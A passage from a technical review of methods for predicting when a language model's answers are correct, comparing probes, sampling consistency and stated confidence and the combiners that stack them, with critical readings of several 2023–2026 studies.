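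Gabriel and Wang found that the correlation between the first-token score and sample agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. A logistic regression on both improved AUROC by 0.021 on average over the first-token score alone. The largest gain, 0.045, was for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the correlation was lowest. Sampling therefore adds some information, but less than the compute it requires might suggest. These results cover only short factual answers. In a long answer or a mathematical solution, the first word does little to determine the rest. Gabriel and Wang also warn that the first-token score, like sampling, will miss confident errors.

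Output probabilities can also predict correctness as well as a probe does. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate programs that pass their tests from programs that fail, mostly in diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing it token by token. They compared attempts at the same problem, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising easy problems. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 and a score based on token entropy 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model, the probe reached 0.677 and the log-probability of the program 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and they chose the probe's layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe.

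Two signals with similar AUROC values can still carry different information. Combining a probe at 0.842 with an entropy score at 0.838 would raise AUROC by several points if the two misrank different programs, but would gain nothing if they misrank the same ones. Miglani and colleagues did not combine their probe with the output probabilities, so their results don't show which is the case.

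## Building the combined predictor

Measuring the overlap between signals shows whether combining them could help, but testing whether it does requires fitting a combined predictor and scoring it on new questions. The usual method is stacking, which trains one predictor, called the combiner, on the outputs of others. Stacking a probe with sampling consistency and stated confidence takes eight steps.

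1. Label the answers. Decide which answer the predictor will score, usually the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and grade it against a reference. People should check a sample of the grades. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, had two annotators grade 400 short answers without seeing the automatic grade. The automatic grader agreed with them on 98.8% and 96.2% of the answers, and they agreed with each other on 97.5%.
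2. Split by question. Ghosh and colleagues put 60% of the questions in a training set, 20% in a calibration set and 20% in a test set. All answers to one question must go into the same set. If a researcher samples ten answers per question and scatters them at random, nearly every question ends up on both sides of the split, and a probe can score well by recognising questions it has seen.
3. Train the probe on the training questions, choosing the layer and the other settings without looking at the rest.
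4. Compute out-of-fold probe scores. Divide the training questions into five groups, called folds. Train a probe on four folds, use it to score the fifth, and rotate until every training question has a score from a probe that did not train on it. Then train a final probe on all the training questions, for use on every later question.
5. Put the signals on a common scale.
6. Fit the combiner. Its inputs are the out-of-fold probe scores, the consistency scores and the stated confidences of the training questions, and its target is the correctness labels.
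7. Calibrate on the calibration questions. A common method, Platt scaling, takes the combiner's raw output z and fits two numbers, c and d, in p = σ(c·z + d). If the combiner is overconfident, c comes out below 1.
8. Test once on the held-out questions, with every weight frozen. Compare the result with the best single signal, picked on the calibration questions.

Ghosh and colleagues added two checks on the probe that are useful in step 3. They trained the same classifier on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the question. At the last prompt token, these embeddings carry no information about the question, so the classifier should score close to 0.5. They dropped one combination of model and dataset where it scored 0.634. They also treated one probe for the smallest model as noise because its AUROC was 0.708 on 16 calibration questions but 0.33 on 12 test questions at the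 same layer.

### Why the combiner needs out-of-fold scores

A combiner fitted to the probe's scores on the questions used to train the probe gives the probe too much weight, because the probe is more accurate on those questions than it will be on new ones.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right. A probe with thousands of weights classifies 98% of its training answers correctly, but only 70% of new ones. Agreement between samples needs no training, and it points the right way for 75% of answers, old or new. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each signal be either high or low, and let the two make independent errors. The best combiner then adds or subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds for each signal, ln(hits/misses). (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).)

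This amount is ln(75/25), or 1.10, for agreement. It should be ln(70/30), or 0.85, for the probe, but a combiner fitted only on training scores computes ln(98/2), or 3.89. That combiner will treat new answers very differently from one that uses 0.85.

| Probe | Agreement | Probability from the combiner fitted on training scores | Probability from the combiner fitted on out-of-fold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
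| High | High | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| High | Low | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Low | High | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Low | Low | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The last column matches the share of new answers that are correct. The combiner fitted on training scores follows the probe whenever the signals conflict, so it classifies 70% of new answers correctly, which is worse than using agreement alone.

The problem grows as the probe trains longer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, fine-tuned a whole language model to predict correctness on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The Brier score kept falling on training examples. On held-out questions from the same dataset it fell and then rose, and on other datasets it rose from a minimum of 0.184 to 0.258.

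Folds must also be split by question. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how a model's confidence changes during a conversation, records the model's hidden states at two turns for each question. It puts both turns in the same fold, so a probe is never tested on a question it was trained on.

Chauhan and colleagues combined consistency scores, token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True). None of these signals requires training, so they did not need out-of-fold scoring. A researcher who adds a probe to their set-up does need it.

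The final probe trains on 25% more questions than each of the five fold probes, so its scores may be somewhat better than the ones the combiner learned from. The calibration step corrects part of this mismatch, because it uses the final probe.

### Putting the signals on a common scale

The signals differ in direction and range. Entropy is high when the model is uncertain, while the other signals are high when it is confident. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) converts every uncertainty score into a confidence score before comparing methods.

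Chauhan and colleagues convert semantic entropy H into a score, 1 − H / ln(m + 1), where m is the number of samples drawn in addition to the original answer. In the Melbourne example, the eleven answers split into groups of 7, 3 and 1, which gives an entropy of 0.86 and a score of 0.64. They measure stated confidence from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

Some conversions depend on the other questions in the dataset. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips one combined score and rescales it to between 0 and 1 across the whole dataset. A deployed predictor scores one question at a time, so its developer has to take the limits from the training questions and keep them fixed.

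The same score can mean different things for different signals. A stated confidence of 0.95 provides little information if the model states 0.95 for almost every answer, whereas a probe may rarely output 0.95. A fixed-weight average ignores this difference. Logistic regression learns a separate weight for each signal, but it usually penalizes large weights, and the penalty affects signals equally only if their spreads are similar. The usual remedy is to subtract each signal's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the training questions.

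If a signal is already a probability, such as a probe score, its log-odds are often a better input, because independent evidence adds up in log-odds. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so an agreement rate of 10 out of 10 has to be adjusted first. Adding half a sample to both the agreeing and disagreeing counts changes that rate to 10.5 out of 11, or 0.955.

The combiner also needs a rule for missing signals. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, 158 of the 1,000 questions lacked at least one signal, which left 842 matched questions. A deployed predictor has to score such questions too, for example with a second combiner fitted without the missing signal.

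### Fixed weights that need no labels

Some combiners have weights that their designers set by hand. These combiners suit developers who have no graded answers or who see only a model's text. The three best-known ones don't use a probe.

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which combines sampling consistency with the model's own assessment of its answer. It samples five more answers at a temperature of 1.0, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. It compares each sample with the original answer:

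oᵢ = 0.8 sᵢ + 0.2 rᵢ

Here sᵢ comes from an entailment model and is high when the two answers do not contradict each other, and rᵢ is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The average of the five values is the observed consistency, O. BSDetector then asks the model two follow-up questions about whether its answer is correct. "Correct" scores 1, "incorrect" 0 and "not sure" 0.5, and the average is S. Chen and Mueller chose this format because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always gave one above 90. The final score is

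C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S

Chen and Mueller argue that self-assessment can catch a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, but their weights limit this effect. If all five samples agree and the model then marks its answer incorrect twice, the score is still 0.70. An answer with a consistency of 0.5 that the model marks correct twice gets 0.65. They write that the 0.7 weight should rise with trust in the model's self-assessment, but their formula applies it to consistency, so a developer who trusts self-assessment more should lower it.

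Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the observation that a model may state high confidence in several answers that cannot all be true. Their example is a model that knows nothing about a person and assigns 60% to a birth year of 1980 and 60% to 1990. Their method, DiNCo, generates alternative answers, called distractors, asks the model for its confidence in each one separately, and divides:

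normalized confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) · u(c) · v(c))

Here f(c₀) is the confidence in the original answer, and the sum runs over the distractors. The factor u(c) reduces the weight of a distractor that repeats another one, and v(c) reduces the weight of one that does not contradict the original answer. Both factors come from an entailment model. DiNCo's score is the unweighted average of the normalized confidence and the sampling consistency.

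If the model states 0.95 for Melbourne, 0.80 for Sydney and 0.25 for Adelaide, the total is 2.00 and the normalized confidence in Melbourne is 0.475. Averaging this with an agreement rate of 0.60 gives 0.54. Without normalization, the average would be 0.78.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin average the two parts because generating an answer and judging one can give different results. For each of 1,000 trivia questions, they took ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B. The answer the model was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 questions. They measured these ratings with P(True), but their term "verbalized confidence" covers both P(True) and a number the model states.

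DiNCo cannot correct a firmly held misconception. If the model assigns 0.95 confidence to Sydney and almost none to any alternative, the total stays below 1 and the formula leaves the 0.95 unchanged. Averaging it with ten samples that all answer Sydney then raises the score to 0.98.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine consistency with the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. They do not use stated confidence, although they call token probability "confidence". The score measures uncertainty and is a product:

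u = u_info × u_cons, where u_cons = (1/M) Σ (1 − gᵢ)

The term u_info is high when the answer's tokens are improbable. In one version, it is the average negative log-probability per token. The number gᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar in meaning the answer is to the i-th of M samples. The paper calls the product of the two terms a heuristic and reports that it did better than their sum.

CoCoA multiplies its two uncertainty terms, so when every sample has the same meaning as the answer, u_cons is 0 and the combined uncertainty is also 0, however improbable the tokens are. Adding the terms would keep the evidence from token probability, which is the only evidence left in such cases.

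Chauhan and colleagues implement CoCoA differently. They multiply two confidence scores, token probability and similarity, so a low value on either one lowers the result. Suppose Melbourne has a token probability of 0.5 and 60% agreement, and another answer has an average token probability of 0.3 and samples that all agree in meaning. The original rule gives uncertainties of 0.28 and 0, so it ranks the second answer higher. Their version gives confidences of 0.40 and 0.30, so it ranks Melbourne higher. Their finding that CoCoA was never the best scorer therefore applies to their version of the rule.

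### Weights learned from labelled answers

With graded answers, a researcher can fit the weights. The simplest choice is a tuned weighted average of K signals:

score = w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, with every weight between 0 and 1 and a total of 1

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes this combiner, and the software package *UQLM* (2025) offers it with default, user-chosen or tuned weights. The default signals follow BSDetector. Chauhan and colleagues tune the weights by trying 1,000 settings and keeping the one with the highest AUROC.

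A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest input. If all the signals are near 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time, no choice of weights can bring the score down to 0.6. Tuning the weights for AUROC does not penalize this overconfidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, the weighted average had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for logistic regression on the same signals.

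Logistic regression adds an intercept, allows any weight, including negative ones, and turns the sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, p = σ(z)

Fitting with an intercept makes the average prediction equal the share of correct training answers, so the output is usually close to calibrated on similar questions. Overlapping signals split the weight, which makes the weights hard to interpret. A signal with a small weight may still be informative on its own.

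Take illustrative weights for the three signals:

z = −3 + 2.5 probe + 2.5 agreement + 0.5 stated

An answer much like the Melbourne one, with a probe score of 0.70, agreement of 0.60 and a stated confidence of 0.95, gets z = 0.725 and a probability of 0.67. A confidently wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, with a probe score of 0.25, agreement of 1.00 and the same stated confidence, gets z = 0.6 and a probability of 0.65. Compared with the first answer, its lower probe score reduces the log-odds by 1.125, but its higher agreement adds 1.0.

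The formula cannot lower the weight on agreement when the probe score is low, because each signal contributes the same amount whatever the others are. An interaction term removes this restriction:

z = −3 + 2.5 probe + 2.5 agreement + 0.5 stated − 2 × agreement × (1 − probe)

The two probabilities become 0.59 and 0.29. The new term raises the probe's weight from 2.5 to 2.5 + 2 × agreement. The weight is 4.5 for unanimous answers, which agreement doesn't help rank.

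The table compares the rules on the same two answers. The first row uses BSDetector's weights, with stated confidence in place of its follow-up questions.

| Combiner | Answer like Melbourne | Repeated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 agreement + 0.3 stated | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Equal-weight average of all three | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression with interaction | 0.59 | 0.29 |

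The interaction also lowers the score of the Melbourne-like answer, because that answer's probe score is below 1. In a real fit, the researcher would estimate all the weights together, and the intercept would probably rise to compensate. If only 30 of 500 training answers are self-consistent errors, the interaction's weight depends largely on those 30. The researcher should therefore use cross-validation, which repeats the fit with different folds held out, to decide whether to keep the interaction.

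Tree ensembles find interactions without a researcher specifying them. A decision tree splits the answers by thresholds, for example agreement above 0.9 and then probe below 0.4, and predicts the share of correct answers in each final group, or leaf. A random forest averages many trees fitted to random samples of the data:

p = (1/T) Σ fₜ(s)

Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors, and converts their sum to a probability. Tree ensembles can express a rule such as "ignore agreement when the probe score is low" or represent a signal that matters only above some threshold. Their predictions are step functions, so they stay constant beyond the range of the training data, whereas those of logistic regression keep rising or falling.

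Trees need more data than logistic regression because each leaf must hold enough answers to estimate a proportion. Chauhan and colleagues searched over forests with trees 4, 6 or 8 levels deep. With 700 training questions, a full tree with 4 levels has 16 leaves and about 44 answers in each, while one with 8 levels has 256 leaves and fewer than 3 answers in each. Averaging hundreds of trees reduces the resulting noise but does not remove it. In their tests, logistic regression levelled off at 100 to 300 labelled answers in most settings, and the tree ensembles needed 300 to 500.

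### Feeding activations and scores into one network

A researcher can skip the separate probe and give a single classifier the whole hidden state h along with the other signals:

z = w · h + w₁ agreement + w₂ stated + b

In this linear form, the classifier is a probe plus two extra terms, so it is no more expressive than stacking with logistic regression. It is also harder to fit, because the activations alone can fit the training labels almost perfectly. That leaves few errors for agreement and stated confidence to correct, so their weights stay small. Stacking avoids this problem by using out-of-fold probe scores, but a single classifier has no intermediate score to replace. The usual remedies are to penalize the activation weights w more heavily than the other two weights, or to compress the activations h to a few dozen numbers first.

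A network with a hidden layer is more expressive than a stacked combiner. Activations carry information about the topic and type of question, so the network could learn to rely on agreement between samples for arithmetic and on the activations for popular misconceptions. A stacked combiner can do this only if the type of question is one of its inputs. The network can also learn domain cues, such as which topics the language model usually gets right in the training data. Chauhan and colleagues tested only closed models, whose hidden states they could not read, and they leave open how well combinations with internal signals would work.

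### Merging the signals inside the model

Two methods from 2026 change the language model itself so that one signal carries information from another. Neither covers all three signals.

Xu and colleagues combine the model's written reasoning with its hidden states. Their method, IPoET, uses an estimator, a separate copy of the model with a linear output on its last hidden state. All of the copy's weights train to predict whether an answer is correct, which makes the estimator much larger than a probe. Training starts by rewarding the language model for correct answers, and then fits the estimator to graded answers from that model. After that, two stages alternate:

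- With the estimator frozen, the language model trains by reinforcement learning. Apart from a term for correct formatting, its reward is y − (s − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the estimator's score.
- With the language model frozen, the estimator trains on freshly sampled and graded answers, because the model's way of answering has changed.

A correct answer gets a reward of 0.96 if the estimator scores it 0.8, and 0.19 if the estimator scores it 0.1. A wrong answer gets −0.64 and −0.01 for the same two scores. The model never states a confidence, but its reward is therefore higher when it answers correctly and when its reasoning helps the estimator give wrong answers low scores.

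Xu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems. In all four settings, IPoET had the best AUROC and Brier score on questions from the training domain. Its AUROC was up to 0.043 higher than that of an estimator trained once on a model rewarded only for correctness. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the alternation, because in the main comparison they matched the number of training steps for a rival method that trains stated confidence, but not for the estimator trained once.

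Xu and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence helps an estimator judge answers. One estimator scored answers from a model trained to state its confidence, and another scored answers from a model trained only to be correct. The first estimator did worse on most measures. The researchers suggest that the self-assessment diluted the evidence in the reasoning. However, the answers came from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stated confidence.

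In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to get a model to convey the information from ten samples in a single stated confidence. This would matter most to outside users of closed models. Cacioli preregistered the plan and its stopping rules. The model, Gemma 3 4B, initially stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

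For each of 2,000 trivia questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and counted the correct ones. The count set the target confidence, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that percentage, and planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false statements.

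The planned experiment failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the result met the decision rule for stopping. After filtering, 963 of the remaining 1,107 questions had a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages reached 0.501, so the gain came from matching percentages to questions. Accuracy had fallen with the filter and fell again without it, to 49.7%. The AUROC of 0.774 therefore applies to a model that answers differently from the original.

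The new stated confidence is close to a yes-or-no judgement. The model wrote 5% for 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% for 498. Answers marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Recalibration could not rank the answers within either group.

Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples and concludes that the fine-tuned model keeps about three quarters of that signal. The comparison is misleading because the samples are scored by how many are correct, which requires the answer key. A deployed system can compute agreement among samples, but agreement would be high if the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, while the number correct would be zero. The training target is therefore closer to the P(IK) target of Kadavath and colleagues, the share of correct samples, than to sampling consistency.

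A probe on the unmodified model did better than the trained model's stated confidence. At the last layer and the last answer token, which Cacioli treats as the main configuration, the probe had an AUROC of 0.805 on the test questions. It was trained on the same 2,000 questions and did not change the model's answers.

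## Gains on the training domain and on closely related datasets

When test questions resemble the training questions, combining signals usually raises AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 over the best single signal. The gain depends on which single signal is the baseline and whether the researcher picked it before or after seeing the test results. The largest study combines sampling consistency and stated confidence with token probabilities but has no probe. The most direct test of combining a probe with semantic entropy leaves out stated confidence.

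### Four closed models and nine datasets

Chauhan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five sets of 1,000 short-answer questions covering mathematics (BigMath and OpenR1-Math), facts (HotpotQA and SimpleQA) and reading comprehension (DROP). They also used two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where test cases determine whether a program is correct. For long answers, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. A grading model split each paragraph into about 32 claims and checked them against Wikipedia, and the predictor scored each claim separately.

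For short answers, the combiner received 19 scores. Seven measure agreement among ten sampled answers, six come from the token probabilities of the original answer, and four combine token probabilities with sampling. The other two are stated confidence and P(True).

Each combiner was trained on 70% of the questions and scored on the other 30%, with results averaged over 25 random splits. Counting the two programming sets as one gives eight datasets and 32 settings. The best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of them. The exceptions were BigMath for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.85 against 0.86) and SimpleQA for GPT-4o mini, where both scored 0.78 after rounding.

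Chauhan and colleagues note that their baseline is too strong because they picked the best single scorer on the test questions, which a developer could not do. But they also picked the best of four combiners on those questions, which favours the ensemble. A fairer test fixes the combiner in advance. Logistic regression, which they recommend as the default, beats the best single scorer in 25 settings, ties in 5 and loses in 2, based on their results to two decimals.

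The table gives average AUROC over the 20 short-answer settings.

| Predictor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.72 |
| Entailment between the answer and its samples, the best single scorer overall | 0.75 |
| Best single scorer in each setting, picked on test questions | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on all 19 scores | 0.81 |
| Best of four combiners in each setting, picked on test questions | 0.82 |

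Logistic regression gains about 0.02 over the hindsight baseline and 0.05 over using the entailment score on every dataset. A developer's gain probably lies between these figures, because labelled answers help the developer choose a scorer but don't guarantee the best choice.

The best single scorer is hard to choose without labels. P(True) was the best for Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, with an AUROC of 0.86, but it reached only 0.68 for GPT-4o on the same questions. Chauhan and colleagues argue that the labels needed to find the best scorer are already enough to train an ensemble, so the extra labelling work is negligible. Their claim that CoCoA is never the top scorer holds only if the ensembles count as scorers, because CoCoA was the best single scorer for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BigMath and HotpotQA.

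The best combiner's gain over the best single scorer was largest on DROP, at 0.05 on average, and smallest on SimpleQA, at 0.02. It was 0.01 to 0.02 for programs and 0.01 to 0.04 for claims in long answers. The type of combiner mattered most on OpenR1-Math, where only the tree-based methods improved on P(True) alone for Gemini 2.5 Flash. P(True) reached 0.86, compared with 0.90 for a random forest, 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.80 for a weighted average.

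Some of these figures are based on few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of the 1,000 HotpotQA questions correctly, which leaves about 70 wrong answers in the whole dataset and about 21 in a test split. The 25 splits reuse the same questions, so the published confidence intervals understate how much the result could change with new questions. Chauhan and colleagues find gains from as few as 100 labels, but 100 labelled answers from this model would include only about seven errors. For a model that is rarely wrong, the number of labelled errors matters more than the total number of labels.

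The best ensemble also had the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Much of this advantage comes from training the combiners on graded answers, while the single scores were not recalibrated. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.54. Platt scaling on the same labels would have removed most of that error without adding a second signal.

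### Ensembles with restricted access

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the short-answer tests with fewer signals, to imitate developers who see only text and developers who do not want to pay for sampling. The averages over the 20 settings are:

| Scores available | Best single scorer | Best ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 0.007 |
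| All 19 | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.031 |

Combining six scores computed from the same token probabilities adds almost nothing, because they carry largely the same information. The combination beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 settings. The text-only ensemble beat the best text-only scorer in 19 of 20. On average, though, it trails the full ensemble by 0.03, which is as much as the full ensemble gains over the best single scorer. This doesn't support Chauhan and colleagues' claim that the text-only ensemble is nearly as effective as the full one.

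The one large exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, where the text-only ensemble reached 0.857 and the full ensemble 0.822. Extra inputs can hurt a combiner that has only about 49 wrong answers to learn from. However, the best text-only scorer (0.828) also beat the best scorer overall (0.818), which should not happen if both figures come from the same answers and splits, because the full set includes every text-only scorer. The two rows may come from different runs, so this case is weak evidence that token probabilities hurt performance.

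### Moving to a companion dataset

To test transfer within a domain, Chauhan and colleagues trained each ensemble on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind. They did this in both directions for BigMath and OpenR1-Math, HotpotQA and SimpleQA, and rivers and mushrooms. For code, they tested only the transfer from problems solved by a program that reads input and prints output to problems solved by writing a function. This gives 28 settings.

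The transferred ensemble beat the best single scorer in 23 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 3. The losses were small, with scores of 0.85 against 0.86 on BigMath for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.77 against 0.78 on SimpleQA for GPT-4o mini, and 0.79 against 0.81 on code for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with an ensemble trained on the target dataset itself, the transferred ensemble scored no lower in 13 settings and at most 0.03 lower in the others.

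The baseline in this test is demanding because it is the best single scorer on the target dataset. But the researchers again chose the combiner for each setting by its test results. A developer who moves a predictor to an unlabelled dataset has to choose the combiner beforehand, and the best one may differ between the original dataset and the new one.

The river and mushroom prompts share one template, but other companion datasets differ greatly. GPT-4o answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 27% of the SimpleQA questions. Because nearly every answer in its training data is right, a combiner trained on HotpotQA is likely to give probabilities that are much too high on SimpleQA, which the AUROC comparison would not show.

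Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, or from one language model to another. They say performance may fall much further in those cases.

### Semantic entropy with a correctness probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with semantic entropy, a measure of sampling consistency. The experiments used four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions rewritten without answer options. Another language model graded the answers. The probe predicts from the last token of the prompt whether the answer will be correct. The method computes semantic entropy from ten samples and combines the two scores with a logistic regression.

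The new results build on a 2024 workshop paper by Miao Xiong and colleagues, *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*. That paper reportedly found that entropy-based scores and correctness probes correlate only moderately, that simple combinations can beat either alone, and that entropy did better than probes on knowledge questions such as TriviaQA. The new results show that this ranking depends on the model.

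| Model, on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Probe | Rank correlation | Both | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.863 | −0.021 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.910 | 0.022 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 | 0.785 | 0.033 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.796 | −0.027 |

Gemma has the lowest correlation between the two signals and the largest gain from combining them. For two signals that each score 0.752 and have a correlation of 0.34, the formula for normally distributed scores gives 0.80 for the best combination, close to the 0.785 that Phillips and colleagues observed. This is only a rough check, because the correlation was computed over right and wrong answers together.

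The Qwen results show most clearly why a probe can help. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, had the same entropy, zero. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Phillips and colleagues show this in a plot but do not report the probe's AUROC on these answers alone.

In the other two datasets, the combination helped less. The figures are averages over the four models.

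| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| BioASQ | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Adding semantic entropy reliably improved the probe, raising its AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the probe to semantic entropy helped in only 5. Phillips and colleagues describe consistent AUROC improvements over entropy-only baselines on all three datasets, but this is roughly right only for two weaker baselines. Adding the probe improved the AUROC of average token log-probability in 10 of the 12 combinations, and that of a semantic entropy probe in 9.

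The way they fitted the combiner may explain this. They trained it on the same 700 questions as the probe, using the probe's scores on its own training data. They acknowledge that this introduces a "mild optimistic bias", which they say strong regularization reduces but does not eliminate. The bias would give the probe too much weight and keep the combination's results close to the probe's even where entropy is much better. For Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy alone scored 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. Fitting the combiner on out-of-fold probe scores might turn some of these losses into gains, although with only 150 test questions per combination, many of the smaller differences could be chance.

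Phillips and colleagues also tested using the score to decide whether a system should answer. They used calibration questions to choose a threshold meant to achieve a target error rate, then measured how far the error rate on test questions was from that target, for targets between 5% and 30%. The combination came closer to its targets than semantic entropy alone in 5 of 12 cases. On BioASQ, the combination reduced the average gap from 0.071 to 0.061 for Ministral but increased it from 0.197 to 0.389 for Qwen.

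They single out semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception to the benefits of combining signals, and attribute it to the dataset's difficulty. The models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, so a system can meet a 10% error target only by declining nearly every question. When it declines all of them, the measure uses the model's overall error rate instead, which appears repeatedly in the MedicalQA results.

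### Other ensembles of output signals

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, by Dylan Bouchard and Mohit Singh Chauhan, is a precursor to the study of four closed models. It combines agreement between samples, token probabilities and ratings from a language-model judge in a tuned weighted average, but does not use a probe. The tests used answers from four models on two benchmarks each of arithmetic, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The paper reports that the ensemble beat the best single scorer in 18 of 24 cases by AUROC and in 16 of 24 by F1, a score for yes-or-no decisions that balances missed errors against false alarms.

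An earlier version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, found that logistic regression did worse than most of the scores it combined. The later study of 32 settings found it the most dependable combining method. The two studies differ in their models, datasets and number of signals, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

Chauhan and colleagues also compare their results with *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Yavuz Bakman and colleagues. According to Chauhan and colleagues, that study found that linear ensembles of short-answer scores beat the best single score with only 100 labelled examples, and that a single decision tree was generally uncompetitive. In their own tests, random forests and boosted trees were competitive in most settings.

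*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) claims a much larger gain. It computes 31 features from about 30 Mistral-7B generations per question. The features measure agreement among samples, agreement between a direct answer and a reasoned one, stability when the question is rephrased, and token probabilities. They don't include a probe on hidden states or the model's stated confidence. A gradient-boosted classifier on these features reached an AUROC of 0.81 on seven datasets combined, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy.

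Most of this gain probably comes from differences between the datasets. Mistral's error rate ranged from 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 85% on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts. A predictor that always returned the error rate of a question's dataset would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 on the listed questions. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested within one dataset at a time, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and averaged 0.63. These classifiers had fewer training examples, which may account for part of the drop.

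The baselines also understate the single signals. Bera and colleagues list one entropy feature with an AUROC of 0.28. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, which is higher than the 0.60 they use as the best baseline. Using the reversed feature as the baseline would reduce the gain from 0.22 to about 0.09. They also label an answer correct if its text embedding has a similarity of at least 0.85 to a reference answer's. A correct answer in a long sentence can fall below this threshold, so the labels partly depend on wording. The sizes given for the seven datasets add up to 6,017 questions, not the stated total of 7,617.

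Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, so a detector can compare their reasoning as well as their answers. RACE, a method from *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), checks the consistency of both. In one of the paper's examples, a model must name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith is headquartered. Three of four outputs give New York as the answer, but their reasoning refers to three different companies. Comparing only the answers would suggest that the model is fairly sure.

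RACE first uses a small fine-tuned model to reduce each chain of thought to its essential steps. It then adds four scores with equal weights:

- how often the sampled chains contradict the steps of the main one;
- the entropy of the sampled answers;
- how poorly the main chain predicts the sampled answers, measured by token entropy;
- the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that the shortened version leaves out.

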